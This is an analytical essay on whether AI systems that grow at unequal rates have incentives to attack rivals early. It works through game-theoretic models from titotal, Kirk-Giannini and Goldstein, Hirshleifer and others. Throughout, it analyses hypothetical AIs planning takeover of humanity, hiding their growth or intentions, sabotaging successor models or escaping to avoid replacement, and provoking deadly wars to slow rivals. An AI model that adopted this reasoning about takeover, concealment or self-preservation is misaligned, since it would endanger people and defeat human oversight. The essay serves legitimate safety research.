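# Unequal growth among rival AI systems and the incentive to attack early

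## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve at different speeds. When two of them compete for something they cannot both have, the one that improves faster gains power relative to the other, so the slower one may fare far better in a fight this year than in one three years from now. Writers on AI safety have asked whether this would give the slower system a reason to attack its rivals early. Political scientists have long studied the same reasoning in wars that states start because they expect to be weaker later.

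Suppose system A has a capability of 100 and improves by 10 per cent a year, while system B has a capability of 50 and improves by 60 per cent a year. B overtakes A in a little under two years and is more than twice as strong after four. Suppose also that the winner of a fight would remove the loser for good, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. A formula that turns two sides' strengths into chances of victory is called a contest success function, and this is about the simplest one. A would have a two-in-three chance of winning today, but less than a one-in-three chance after four years. B therefore gains by delaying a fight, and A, if it is going to fight at all, should do so now.

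Swap the growth rates and B becomes the one that loses by waiting. It starts behind and falls further behind every year, so its odds go from poor to very poor. The slower grower's chance of winning, by the date of the fight, looks like this in the two cases:

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower grower starts ahead (100 against 50) | 67% | 58% | 49% | 31% |
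| Slower grower starts behind (50 against 100) | 33% | 26% | 19% | 10% |

A system whose odds of winning are falling should attack early if it attacks at all. Whether it should attack depends on the value of peace, which is what it expects to get if it never attacks. If A could live comfortably beside a much stronger B, attacking today would expose A to a one-in-three chance of destruction for little gain. If A expects B to destroy it as soon as B can, peace is worth almost nothing, and attacking is better than waiting even at the poor odds in the second row of the table.

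### Ahead and behind, fast and slow

The leader is the system with more capability now, and the laggard is the one with less. The faster grower is the system whose capability is rising at the higher proportional rate, and the slower grower is the other one. The leader can be either the faster or the slower grower, and in the first row of the table it is the slower one.

In everyday use, and in some of the literature, "lagging" can mean either starting later or growing more slowly. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a rivalry between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broadly human abilities or better. Their laggard is the system that starts later, and they call the delay between the two starts the lag time. They assume that every system takes the same time after its creation to reach the point where it is acting freely and can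 plan and carry out an attack or a defence, so their laggard does not develop more slowly than its rival.

A short delay can become a wide gap in capability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which one project leads another by six months. Each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, where the system begins to drive most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The first project therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the second reaches the crossover. Bostrom considers this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A system's level of capability is distinct from its rate of growth, but the two may rise together. Both projects in the example follow the same path, yet the leader also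 grows faster for part of the race because it reaches the steep part of the path first.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of outcome

Elimination is any act that permanently removes a rival's power to compete: deleting it, seizing its computing resources, or sabotaging its development so badly that it never recovers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly define an attack as permanently disempowering any target that has not mounted a defence. Temporary harm does not count. A computer virus that sets a rival back three months delays the shift in power but leaves the rival able to compete.

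In a preventive attack, the attacker strikes because it expects its relative power to fall, though no attack on it is imminent. In a preemptive attack, the attacker strikes because it believes the other side is about to. If A attacks B this year because it expects B to overtake it, A's attack is preventive. If B notices A's preparations and strikes first, B's attack is preemptive. Governments do not always keep to this usage. The George W. Bush administration presented its 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly as preemptive, and most international lawyers regard a preventive war without United Nations approval as illegal.

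One kind of attack can lead to the other. B would prefer to wait, since it gains from delay, but it can wait only if A does not attack. Once B understands why A might attack early, it has grounds to expect an attack and so a reason to attack first.

An outcome is unipolar if one system removes or permanently outclasses every serious rival, and multipolar if several survive with real power. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) draws the same contrast between a "singleton", a single AI that controls everything, and a "stable-ish" equilibrium among several AIs. The qualifier "-ish" is sensible because AIs that coexist today may still fight later.

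Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that people would be safer in a multipolar outcome, where many AGIs survive, than in one where a single AGI wins. Suppose that one AGI in ten has values aligned with humanity's. A single winner would have a ten per cent chance of being friendly, whereas a large population of survivors would almost certainly include some friendly AGIs. Humans could also join coalitions, as small states do. They are cautious because a long war among AIs could kill human bystanders. An incentive to attack early makes it less likely that many AGIs survive, and it makes the period before one side wins more violent.

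### Where the claim comes from

The pseudonymous blogger titotal stated the claim in *AGI Battle Royale*, an Effective Altruism Forum post dated 22 September 2022 on the forum's *AI takeoff* index page. Titotal argued that a hostile AI does not have unlimited time to gather the strength to overpower humanity, because other AIs with incompatible goals will keep appearing. This was a reply to the familiar story in which such an AI hides its intentions for years while it prepares. On this account, an AI that improves quickly can tolerate some extra enemies and wait until its chance of success stops rising. An AI that cannot keep up attacks at once, "no matter how slim the odds", because it is doomed either way. The quoted phrase comes from titotal's summary of the post, which Grilo reprinted in *titotal on AI risk scepticism* (2024).

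The post describes two pressures to attack early. The first is that new AIs keep arriving, and titotal's calculations deal mostly with this. The second is that existing AIs grow at different rates, which titotal discusses in a passage on why alliances between AIs would not last. In that passage, titotal argues that the fastest grower can accept a policy of waiting, while a slow grower sees its rivals leaving it behind and has a very strong incentive to destroy them as soon as it can. This is the claim in its plainest form, but titotal argues it in only a few sentences and does not separately model two existing rivals growing at different rates.

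In the post, titotal borrows some standard assumptions from arguments about AI risk to see what follows from them, without vouching for them. The conclusion is fairly reassuring in one respect, because a world of desperate, badly prepared AIs would produce many failed attacks, and people would have plenty of warning.

### What the claim assumes

The step from "this system is growing slowly" to "this system should attack now" needs at least five things to be true.

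1. The systems have conflicting goals. Titotal gets this from the picture of an AI as an unbounded maximiser, which wants as much as possible of one thing and has no use for a world that someone else has filled with another. Even two AIs that both want paperclips are enemies if they want different paperclips. Titotal later argued against that picture. As Grilo summarises the argument, developers build AI largely by trial and error, and a fanatical system tends to rebel too soon and get itself deleted, so milder systems with more varied goals should win out. Between systems of that sort peace would be worth more and early attack less.

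2. They pursue those goals strategically. A system may be very capable and still never ask how its position will look in two years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein confine their analysis to AGIs that seek power, make plans on the basis of a model of the world, and understand what gaining and keeping power would do for them. Their conclusions are conditional on at least one such system existing.

3. They can estimate each other's growth. A slower grower has to know that it is the slower one. Capability is hard to measure even for developers with full access to their own systems, and a rival has every reason to hide or exaggerate its progress. Mistakes could push in either direction. A system that wrongly thinks it is keeping pace will sit still, whereas a foolish one may badly underestimate the strength it needs and attack too soon, a possibility that titotal raised in another post on Grilo's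 list.

4. They can carry out an effective attack. "Doomed either way" makes a slim chance worth taking, but there has to be a chance. Software is awkward to eliminate, because a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model what it is) can survive on a server that the attacker never finds. The attacker may also face more than one opponent. Titotal pictured a group of AIs that join forces with humanity against whichever of them comes close to winning.

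5. They cannot make a deal that holds. One reader of titotal's post objected that an AI wanting red paperclips and an AI wanting blue ones could agree to fill the universe with both, in proportions that reflect their relative power. Another reader answered that each would go on scheming for the other's share. The second reader was pointing towards what theorists of war call a commitment problem: a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein simply assume that their AGIs do not bargain their way out of conflict, though they defend the assumption. Other researchers treat it as something that engineers might change. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, set out conditions that would have to hold for technical work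 of this kind to succeed.

Dropping each assumption has a different effect. Without conflicting goals, the systems have nothing to fight about. If only the third assumption fails, a slower-growing system may still attack, but at the wrong time or against the wrong rival. The fifth matters most, because even two systems with opposed goals, good information and deadly weapons would do better to divide the prize than to fight over it if each could rely on the other to respect the division.

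### Who the contestants might be

The claim most naturally fits two autonomous AIs, each acting for itself, but we know the least from experience about such pairs.

The rivals can also be an old model and its successor. Developers replace their systems regularly and may alter a system's goals when they do. In titotal's example, the old version's goal is blue paperclips and the new one's is red, and the new one has fewer bugs and more training data. The old version leads only until its successor is finished. Unless it sabotages the successor or escapes, it will fail at its goal. The threat to the old version may be an ordinary software update, on a timetable the developer sets.

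*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to a contest between an AI and humanity. It argues that failures of information and of commitment are especially likely between the two sides, partly because AI capabilities may jump suddenly. If AI keeps improving quickly, humanity is the side growing more slowly, so people have the preventive motive and might shut a system down while they still can. The AI would prefer to wait, unless it expects to be shut down or replaced first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein advise against extending their own model to this contest, because humans have no start date from which to measure a lag and because a struggle to disempower humanity would probably look more like a conventional war than like the cyberattacks they had in mind.

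States and companies with AI programmes are the fourth kind. Here people make the decisions, at least formally, and elimination means crippling a rival's data centres, chips or research. The attacker may have no capable AI of its own, because fear of what the other side's AI will make possible is enough of a motive.

Real events could combine these. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a forecasting group, has nearly all of them at once. Two hostile AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, are ahead of the American model Elara-3 but growing more slowly, because the United States has far more computing power and will soon push Elara-3 well past them. They put their chance of taking over the world at 10 per cent, see that they would lose their lead by waiting, and decide to stir up a war between states. Iranian drones hit a data centre,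 and the stated aim is to slow American AI progress. When the United States responds with restraint, the two AIs instead offer Elara-3 a deal, under which the three divide the universe and design a fourth AI to enforce the terms. The AIs are under full pressure to act early, yet the story ends in a bargain because the scenario gives them a way to enforce one. As fiction, it is not evidence of what real systems would do, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the fifth assumption.

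Researchers can study centuries of wars and crises between states, and they can run games in which power shifts between human volunteers or language models. Autonomous AIs fighting for their own survival have no such history. Findings about states may not carry over to these AIs, because a government has many aims besides defeating its rivals, and nobody can copy a state or quickly delete one.

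## Growth rates and the best time to attack

titotal's post uses a small model to work out when a hostile AI should attack. In the model, the AI must take over from humanity and then beat every other AI that exists at that point.

P(t) is the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds if the AI makes it t years after its creation. Titotal starts P at about 1 per cent, because a new AI has untested plans and few resources, and lets it grow exponentially until it reaches 100 per cent. N(t) is the number of AIs in the fight afterwards, and it grows exponentially too. If all of them were equally strong, each would have a one-in-N chance of winning. Since they probably would not be, titotal treats N as an effective number, which climbs more slowly than the headcount if early arrivals have the advantage and more quickly if latecomers do. The AI's overall chance of success is

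S(t) = P(t) / N(t)

Waiting helps the AI only while P grows proportionally faster than N. In titotal's patient case, P doubles every year and N grows by half, so S grows by a third each year. S rises from 1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent over 6.6 years, at which point P reaches its ceiling. After that, only the rivals are increasing and S falls by a third each year, so the AI should attack as soon as P stops growing. When titotal swaps the two growth rates, S shrinks by a quarter every year, so the AI has its best chance on its first day.

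| Years waited | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6.6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P doubles yearly, N grows by half | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| P grows by half yearly, N doubles | 1.0% | 0.56% | 0.32% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.06% |

In the bottom row, the starting chance does not affect the decision. Whether P starts at 10 per cent or one in a million, S falls by a quarter each year, and the AI does best by attacking at once. In the top row, the starting chance does matter, because it determines how long P takes to reach its ceiling. An AI that starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles its chances each year needs ten years to reach the ceiling, and by then so many rivals exist that its overall chance is under 2 per cent.

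In titotal's model, the best choice is either to attack at once or to wait for certainty, because the chance of success grows exponentially up to a hard ceiling. Real chances would probably level off gradually. If the ratio of success to failure doubles each year, P grows more slowly as it nears 100 per cent. An AI whose rivals increase by half each year should then attack after about six years, when P is about 42 per cent. In titotal's related example of a quick but risky plan, a 50 per cent chance of takeover by year three gives an overall chance of 15 per cent with the same growth in rivals, more than double the chance from waiting for certainty.

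Titotal calls the patient case a "fast-ish takeoff" and the impatient one the "kamikaze" scenario, and adds three more in which AIs try to change their prospects. In the first, a slow-growing AI might delay the arrival of rivals, for instance by getting a competitor to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people and frightens the public into restricting new AI. In titotal's example, this happens in year three, halves the AI's own chance of success and cuts the growth of N from 100 to 20 per cent a year. The AI's overall chance eventually reaches 2 per cent, twice what an immediate attack would have given it. If the scheme takes six years, too many rivals exist by then and immediate attack is better. In the second, several AIs might pool their knowledge so that the group's P grows faster than N, and kill any AI that refused to join. In the third, AIs might keep sabotaging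 whichever of them is closest to winning.

The timing argument is older than the post. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) considered two AIs that could each dominate the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each should act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. One of the example scenarios, "The wars of the desperate AIs", is close to titotal's kamikaze case. Titotal treats the failed attacks mainly as warnings, whereas Sotala imagines some of them doing catastrophic damage before anyone contains them, and suggests that an AI acting too early might kill hundreds of millions of people. An AI's first move might also aim for less than world takeover, such as enough independence to resist takeover attempts by stronger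 AIs.

Titotal's formula fits rivals that have yet to be built better than rivals that already exist. It counts the rivals at the moment of attack, which makes sense if a successful attack on humanity stops anyone from building more AIs. But existing AIs would keep growing afterwards, and an AI that hurried to defeat humanity would still have to face those improving faster than it. The more natural target for a slow-growing AI is its fast-growing rival, and analysing that attack requires a model of two AIs fighting each other.

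### What a lead is worth in a fight

Such a model needs a contest success function, and the choice of function affects the answer. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two families of them. Economists had usually made the outcome depend on the ratio of the resources that the two sides commit. If A and B stand for those resources, the first side's chance of winning is

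A^m / (A^m + B^m)

where m measures how sharply an advantage in resources turns into an advantage in the fight. With m = 1, each side's chance is its share of the total, as in the opening example of A and B. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides:

1 / (1 + e^(k(B − A)))

Here k has the same role as m. The curve is S-shaped and steepest where the sides are equal, so a small addition matters most in an even fight. Hirshleifer thought this fit military experience better, since going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more brings an enormous gain.

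This example uses each side's capability as a proxy for the resources it commits. The leader starts with a capability of 2 and grows by half each year, while the laggard starts at 1 and doubles each year. The laggard overtakes the leader after about 2.4 years under any of these formulas, but how the leader's chance of winning changes before then depends on the formula.

| Leader's chance of winning | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
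|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 67% | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| Ratio form, m = 3 | 89% | 77% | 59% | 38% |
| Difference form, k = 1 | 73% | 73% | 62% | 22% |

Under the ratio form, the leader loses ground from the start, and it loses more each year when m is high. Under the difference form, the leader's advantage is the same after one year as at the start, because both sides add exactly 1 to their strength over that year. The gap widens slightly for about the first six months, then narrows again. A slower-growing leader could therefore wait for a while, but by the third year its advantage has collapsed.

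The two forms also give different results when growth rates are equal. If both sides grow by half each year, the laggard's chance stays at 33 per cent under the ratio form. Under the difference form, with the same strengths and k = 1, the gap grows from 1 to 3.4 in three years, and the laggard's chance falls from 27 to 3 per cent. A laggard can therefore have a reason to attack early even when it is growing as fast as the leader. The gap can even widen for a time when the laggard is growing faster, because a system at 10 that grows by 50 per cent adds 5 in a year, while a system at 100 that grows by 10 per cent adds 10.

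A milder version of this effect can appear in the ratio family too. In *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, Yu (2025) studied formulas that give each contestant a fixed weight regardless of effort, which might represent luck or favouritism. In one example, three contestants make efforts of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a fixed weight of 1. The strongest wins half the time. If everyone's effort doubles, the strongest wins five times in nine, because the fixed weights now count for less. Growth at an equal rate therefore leaves the odds unchanged only when they depend on strength alone.

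Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits a fight on an open and uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective, and that the difference form suits conflicts with hiding places, poor information and a winner who tires or gets distracted. AIs that can leave copies of themselves on distant servers have many hiding places, which favours the difference form. But the difference form gives different results depending on how one measures strength. If A and B are the logarithms of two systems' strengths, it becomes exactly the ratio form. When both systems grow at the same rate, it predicts that the weaker one's chances will fall towards zero if strength means computing power, but that they won't change if strength means a benchmark score that rises by a fixed number of points with every doubling of computing power. Nobody knows which scale would apply to a fight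 between AIs, so the ratio form's rule that the slower grower's odds are always falling is an assumption.

### The four positions

With that qualification, a system's place in the race and its growth rate together give it one of four positions.

| Position | Odds of winning | Wait | Hide | Attack | Submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster leader | Good and rising | Yes, since every year makes it safer | Its rate of growth, or its intentions if they are hostile | Only to forestall an attack, or once its odds stop rising | No reason |
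| Slower leader | Good but falling | Only if it can live with a stronger rival | Its preparations for an attack | The strongest case, because its odds are good now and will get worse | Better to bargain now than after its rival overtakes it |
| Faster laggard | Poor but rising | The strongest case, if its rival lets it | Its growth, until it has caught up | Not yet, unless an attack on it is coming | For a time, to avoid a fight while it is weak |
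| Slower laggard | Poor and falling | Only if peace is tolerable | Copies of itself, in order to survive | At once, if peace is worth less than its slim chance | If the winner would leave it something |

When only two systems compete, either the leader is growing faster than the laggard or the laggard is growing faster than the leader. Titotal's post is mostly about desperate systems, such as a slower-growing laggard. But a slower-growing leader may be the more dangerous attacker, because its attack would probably succeed and it does not have to be desperate to find the attack worthwhile.

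A fast-growing system that needs time has reason to hide its growth or to appear harmless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models the second approach for states. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and State B can start a preventive war before it does. A tries to convince B that it would not use its power to violate B's sovereignty, and the paper examines different sacrifices A could make so that B believes this. Hiding growth requires less sacrifice but can backfire, because a rival that discovers it learns both that it is falling behind and that the other side wanted to conceal this.

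Even an ambitious AI might do better by submitting than by fighting, but the ratio form doesn't allow for this. Under that form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little the other side commits. Hirshleifer regarded this as a crucial flaw, because real countries sometimes surrender without a fight. Under the difference form, a side that commits nothing still has some chance of winning, or keeps some share of the prize, because the winner must find and extract the spoils and will not get them all. In one of his examples, with k = 0.04, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side commits about 66 units of resources and the second commits none. The second keeps just under 7 per cent of the prize and would do worse by fighting.

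Whether mutual peace can last also depends on the formula. If neither side commits anything under the ratio form, the smallest effort by one of them raises its share from 50 to 100 per cent, so peace can never last. Under the difference form, a small effort brings only a small gain, which may be worth less than the effort. With a prize worth 100 to both sides and k = 0.04, each side does best to commit nothing and take half. These examples show that a choice between fighting and losing everything can result from the formula. They do not show that a slower-growing laggard would submit, because they cover only how much effort each side commits to a single contest and leave out growth.

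### Whether to attack at all

Growth rates determine only the best time to attack, not whether attacking is better than peace. If total victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and peace v, an attack with probability p of winning is worthwhile when p is greater than v. If fighting itself causes losses, p must exceed v by enough to make up for them.

Titotal's model leaves out v, the value of peace relative to total victory. The AI maximises its chance of total success, which treats every other outcome as equally worthless and so sets v to zero. Any chance above zero then justifies an attack, so a doomed AI should strike at any odds. This result fails if v is even slightly above zero. If peace is worth 2 per cent of total victory, a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of success is irrational, however fast that chance is shrinking. The rival need not be very kind for peace to be worth that much. A 40 per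 cent chance that the stronger AI will leave the weaker one a twentieth of the world is enough.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, came close to the opposite of titotal's conclusion about weak systems. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and protect itself, which the title calls "basic AI drives". Shulman argued that these drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it, because a lower chance of success also weakens the motive to fight. That motive depends on how the AI rates cooperation against both successful and failed aggression. A weak system that attacks gives up the benefits of cooperation for a small chance of victory, so it has more to lose on balance than a strong one. Shulman suggested building systems whose demands people could easily satisfy, and making credible commitments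 that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could seize.

The two arguments differ on the value of peace. For titotal's unbounded maximisers, coexistence with a stronger rival is only a slow defeat, while Shulman allows that cooperation could be worth something. If it is, an AI with a lower chance of winning has less reason to attack, so a slower-growing leader is more likely to attack than a slower-growing laggard. Assuming no losses from the fighting itself, a slower-growing leader with a 67 per cent chance of winning today should attack unless peace is worth at least two-thirds of total victory. For a slower-growing laggard, that threshold is one-third if its chance of winning is 33 per cent, and one-hundredth if its chance is 1 per cent.

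The payment needed to keep an AI from rebelling against people depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes such payments, gives worked examples. A risk-neutral AI values twice the resources exactly twice as much, so it will give up a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe only for more than half the universe. A risk-averse AI values each extra dollar less than the one before. Forethought uses the formula 1 − e^(−0.01w) for the value of a wealth of w dollars, which can never exceed 1. If this AI has a 50 per cent chance of a successful rebellion and only a 51 per cent chance of being paid if it cooperates, a payment of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An AI 10,000 times less averse to risk would need about $3.94 million.

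By the same formula, a desperate AI with a 1 per cent chance of victory would accept an offer of about $70, even if it thought there was only a 2 per cent chance that anyone would honour the deal. A risk-neutral AI in the same position would want half the universe. Titotal's kamikaze AI is risk-neutral in this sense. If developers could make their AIs even loosely risk-averse, including the one that was falling behind, the case for attacking at hopeless odds would mostly disappear.

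Payments of this kind work only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. Forethought concedes that an extremely powerful AI, nearly certain of success, would choose to rebel, and proposes making deals with AIs before they reach that stage. In a rivalry between AIs, the slower-growing AI therefore becomes easier to buy off as its odds of winning decline, while the faster-growing one becomes harder to buy off. But the slower AI's partner also has less and less reason to keep paying it.

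An AI that cannot win may still be able to do a great deal of damage, which raises the value of a settlement. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, two hostile AIs have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, but a deal gives them a combined 75 per cent of space. They get this much because their opponent hates the destruction a war would cause and would rather take a smaller share than risk losing everything. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound enough. A weak system with dangerous weapons may gain far more by threatening to attack than by attacking.

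### The gain from striking first

Titotal also considers a case where both sides have a choice. Two AIs are preparing to overthrow humanity, and each must decide whether to leave the other alone in the meantime. The numbers in the table can be read as percentage chances of final victory, with A's first in each cell. Where the two add up to less than 100, the remainder is the chance that neither AI wins.

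| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 10, 51 |
| A attacks | 51, 10 | 20, 20 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. A does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both attack and get 20 when they could have had 50 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Titotal notes that an outside party with the power to punish can sometimes resolve such dilemmas, but thinks that here only another AI would be strong enough, and it would want both of them dead.

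Against a rival that waits, however, striking first gains only one point. Suppose that attacking also loses the attacker 2 points, because it uses up resources or alerts humanity. Attacking a rival that waits now brings 49, which is less than the 50 from waiting, so neither side wants to attack first. Attacking a rival that attacks brings 18, which is better than the 10 from waiting. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are now both stable, and each AI will want to do whatever it expects the other to do. This holds for any loss between 1 and 10 points. If the loss is above 10, waiting is always better. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gives a similar condition for an AI and the people who oversee it: peace can be stable only if the AI expects to lose by confronting them.

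Even when restraint is stable, it can require a great deal of trust. If the penalty for striking first is 2 points, A should wait only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that B will wait too. If the penalty is 5 points, 56 per cent is enough. Anything that increases the penalty, such as good defences or backups that survive an attack, therefore makes each side less sensitive to its suspicions of the other.

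Titotal's table gives both AIs the same prospects, so it doesn't account for unequal growth. Suppose instead that B is growing faster and would win the final fight 70 times in 100 if both waited, leaving A with 30. The other numbers stay the same, including the 2-point penalty for attacking. B now has no reason to attack a peaceful A, since it would get 49 instead of 70. A would get 49 by attacking a peaceful B and only 30 if both waited, so A attacks preventively. B can predict this, and it would get 18 by attacking too but only 10 by waiting, so it attacks preemptively. Each ends up with 18, which is worse even for A than the 30 it would get if both waited. The penalty for attacking would have to rise above 21 points before mutual restraint became stable again. A would do better if it could bind itself not to attack, but if B believed a mere promise and lowered its guard, A would gain 19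 points by breaking it.

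## A model built on head starts: lag, attack and defence times

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem* compares lengths of time, whereas Titotal's formula and the contest success functions compare strengths. In its model, one AGI starts before another, and the outcome depends on whether the first can finish an attack before the second finishes a defence. Titotal's weak AI can only attack or wait to lose, but the weaker AGI in this model can also protect itself, which changes who should strike first.

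### The race between attack and defence

The model has four quantities:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AGI needs after its creation before it can begin on an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) is the delay between the two AGIs' starts.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out a defence.

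In the simplest version, the leader always attacks as soon as it can and the laggard always defends as soon as it can. Counting from the leader's creation, the attack arrives on day TT + AT. The laggard starts LT days later, so its defence is ready on day LT + TT + DT. An attack succeeds if the target has no finished defence and fails if it has one. The leader therefore wins when

AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time (TT) appears on both sides and cancels out, so a one-week takeoff gives the same result as a ten-year takeoff, as long as both AGIs take equally long. The lag favours the leader, because a laggard that prepares its defence exactly as fast as the leader prepares its attack will still be too late.

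If the laggard attacks and the leader defends, the lag counts against the attacker. The laggard's attack arrives on day LT + TT + AT and the leader's defence is ready on day TT + DT, so the laggard wins only when

AT + LT < DT

Suppose the lag is 10 days and a defence takes 20. The leader can break through if an attack takes less than 30 days, but the laggard can do so only if an attack takes less than 10. If an attack is quick enough for either to succeed, the leader's arrives first. So when both have the same attack and defence times, a laggard can never beat a leader that attacks at the first opportunity.

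### From lengths of time to probabilities

Nobody knows the values of AT, DT and LT, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to work with guesses. One is to ask only which of the three is longest. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins whatever the lag. The leader also wins if the lag is longer than the attack time, because its attack arrives before the laggard has finished its takeoff. At least one of these conditions holds in four of the six possible orderings. Their example is someone who expects a lag of months and attack and defence times of days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack.

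| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader's attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| LT, AT, DT | 0.70 | Yes |
| LT, DT, AT | 0.20 | Yes |
| DT, AT, LT | 0.01 | Yes |
| DT, LT, AT | 0.01 | Yes |
| AT, LT, DT | 0.04 | Only if LT + DT exceeds AT |
| AT, DT, LT | 0.04 | Only if LT + DT exceeds AT |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome because the leader may also win in the last two rows. For example, if AT is 100, LT is 51 and DT is 50, the attack takes longest but still arrives one day before the defence is ready.

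The other way is to give each quantity a normal distribution and calculate the probability that LT + DT exceeds AT. In one example, the lag averages 60 with a standard deviation of 3, attack time averages 6 and defence time 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. LT + DT then exceeds AT by 57 on average, about 17 standard deviations, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is almost 1. In the other example, the lag averages 15 and attack time 30, each with a standard deviation of 3, while defence time stays the same. LT + DT is then 12 less than AT on average, so the laggard's defence is usually ready in time, and the probability of a unipolar outcome falls to about 0.003.

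Both results are close to certainty partly because the standard deviations are so small. If the lag and the attack time in the second example each had a standard deviation of 10, the probability of a unipolar outcome would be about 20 per cent. Someone who is unsure about these times by a factor of two or three should not get a probability near 0 or 1 from this method.

### Whether defence takes longer than attack

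Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think it quite likely that DT is greater than AT. They picture AGIs fighting mainly by hacking, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds some of them at random. If each side finds one, there is a 1% chance that the defender has found the same flaw as the attacker. If each finds 99, the defender's chance of being safe is still only 1%, because the attacker has almost certainly found the flaw that the defender missed. The defender is sure to be safe only if it finds all 100. Light investment by both sides therefore favours the attacker, but very heavy investment can favour the defender. The researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe call this effect OD scaling.

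This argument is about how often attacks succeed for a given effort, so it only loosely supports a claim about how long attacks and defences take. Some recent figures do concern time. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, summarised the security firm Mandiant's investigations from 2025 and put the mean time to exploit a flaw at an estimated minus seven days, meaning that attackers used a flaw on average a week before its patch came out. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the AI company and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and maintainers of open-source projects had patched only 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them, although many of those reports were recent. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but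 defenders also need to fix them, so a tool that speeds up finding more than fixing helps the attacker.

Other evidence is more favourable to defenders. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American technology firms that had early access to the same model with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds. The number exploited did not change, so the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but the firms did not suffer fewer attacks either. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI agents, in which the defenders patched 54.3 per cent of flaws and the attackers gained a foothold in 28.3 per cent of cases.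 The difference was no longer statistically significant when a defence counted as successful only if it kept services running and stopped every intrusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

These sources don't settle whether DT is greater than AT for two AGIs. Much of the delay in patching comes from overworked volunteers and from users who are slow to install updates, and an AGI defending its own servers would have neither problem.

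### When each side can choose

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next let each AGI weigh an attack against peace. Their rule resembles the earlier one, except that a failed attack no longer counts as total defeat. If the leader's chance of winning is p, it attacks when

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

where V is the value of victory, F the value of a failed attack and N the value of peace. They expect V to be far above N, and N to be somewhat above F. N is low because the laggard will get in the leader's way and may one day overtake and attack it. A failed attack wastes resources and may bring retaliation or a loss of trade, but the attacker survives. With V at 100, N at 20 and F at 15, the leader should attack if its chance of winning is above about 6 per cent. If failure costs nothing, any chance at all is enough.

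In this version, the laggard chooses between preparing a defence and working on its other projects. A defence helps only if the leader attacks and the defence is ready in time, but it then saves the laggard from destruction, so even a small chance of this justifies setting aside other projects. In the model, leaders therefore nearly always attack and laggards nearly always defend, unless failed attacks carry a heavy penalty.

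The prediction barely changes when both AGIs may attack, defend or pursue other goals. A leader that defends successfully still faces a hostile rival, much as it would after a failed attack, so it might as well attack. The laggard risks more, because if it spends its time on an attack and the leader attacks first, it has no defence and loses everything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the laggard will attack only if it is very confident that the leader won't.

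This is nearly the opposite of titotal's claim that the weaker AI attacks first. In *The Polarity Problem*, an AGI that completes its defence is safe from every later attack, so a weak AGI is better off building a defence than gambling on an attack.

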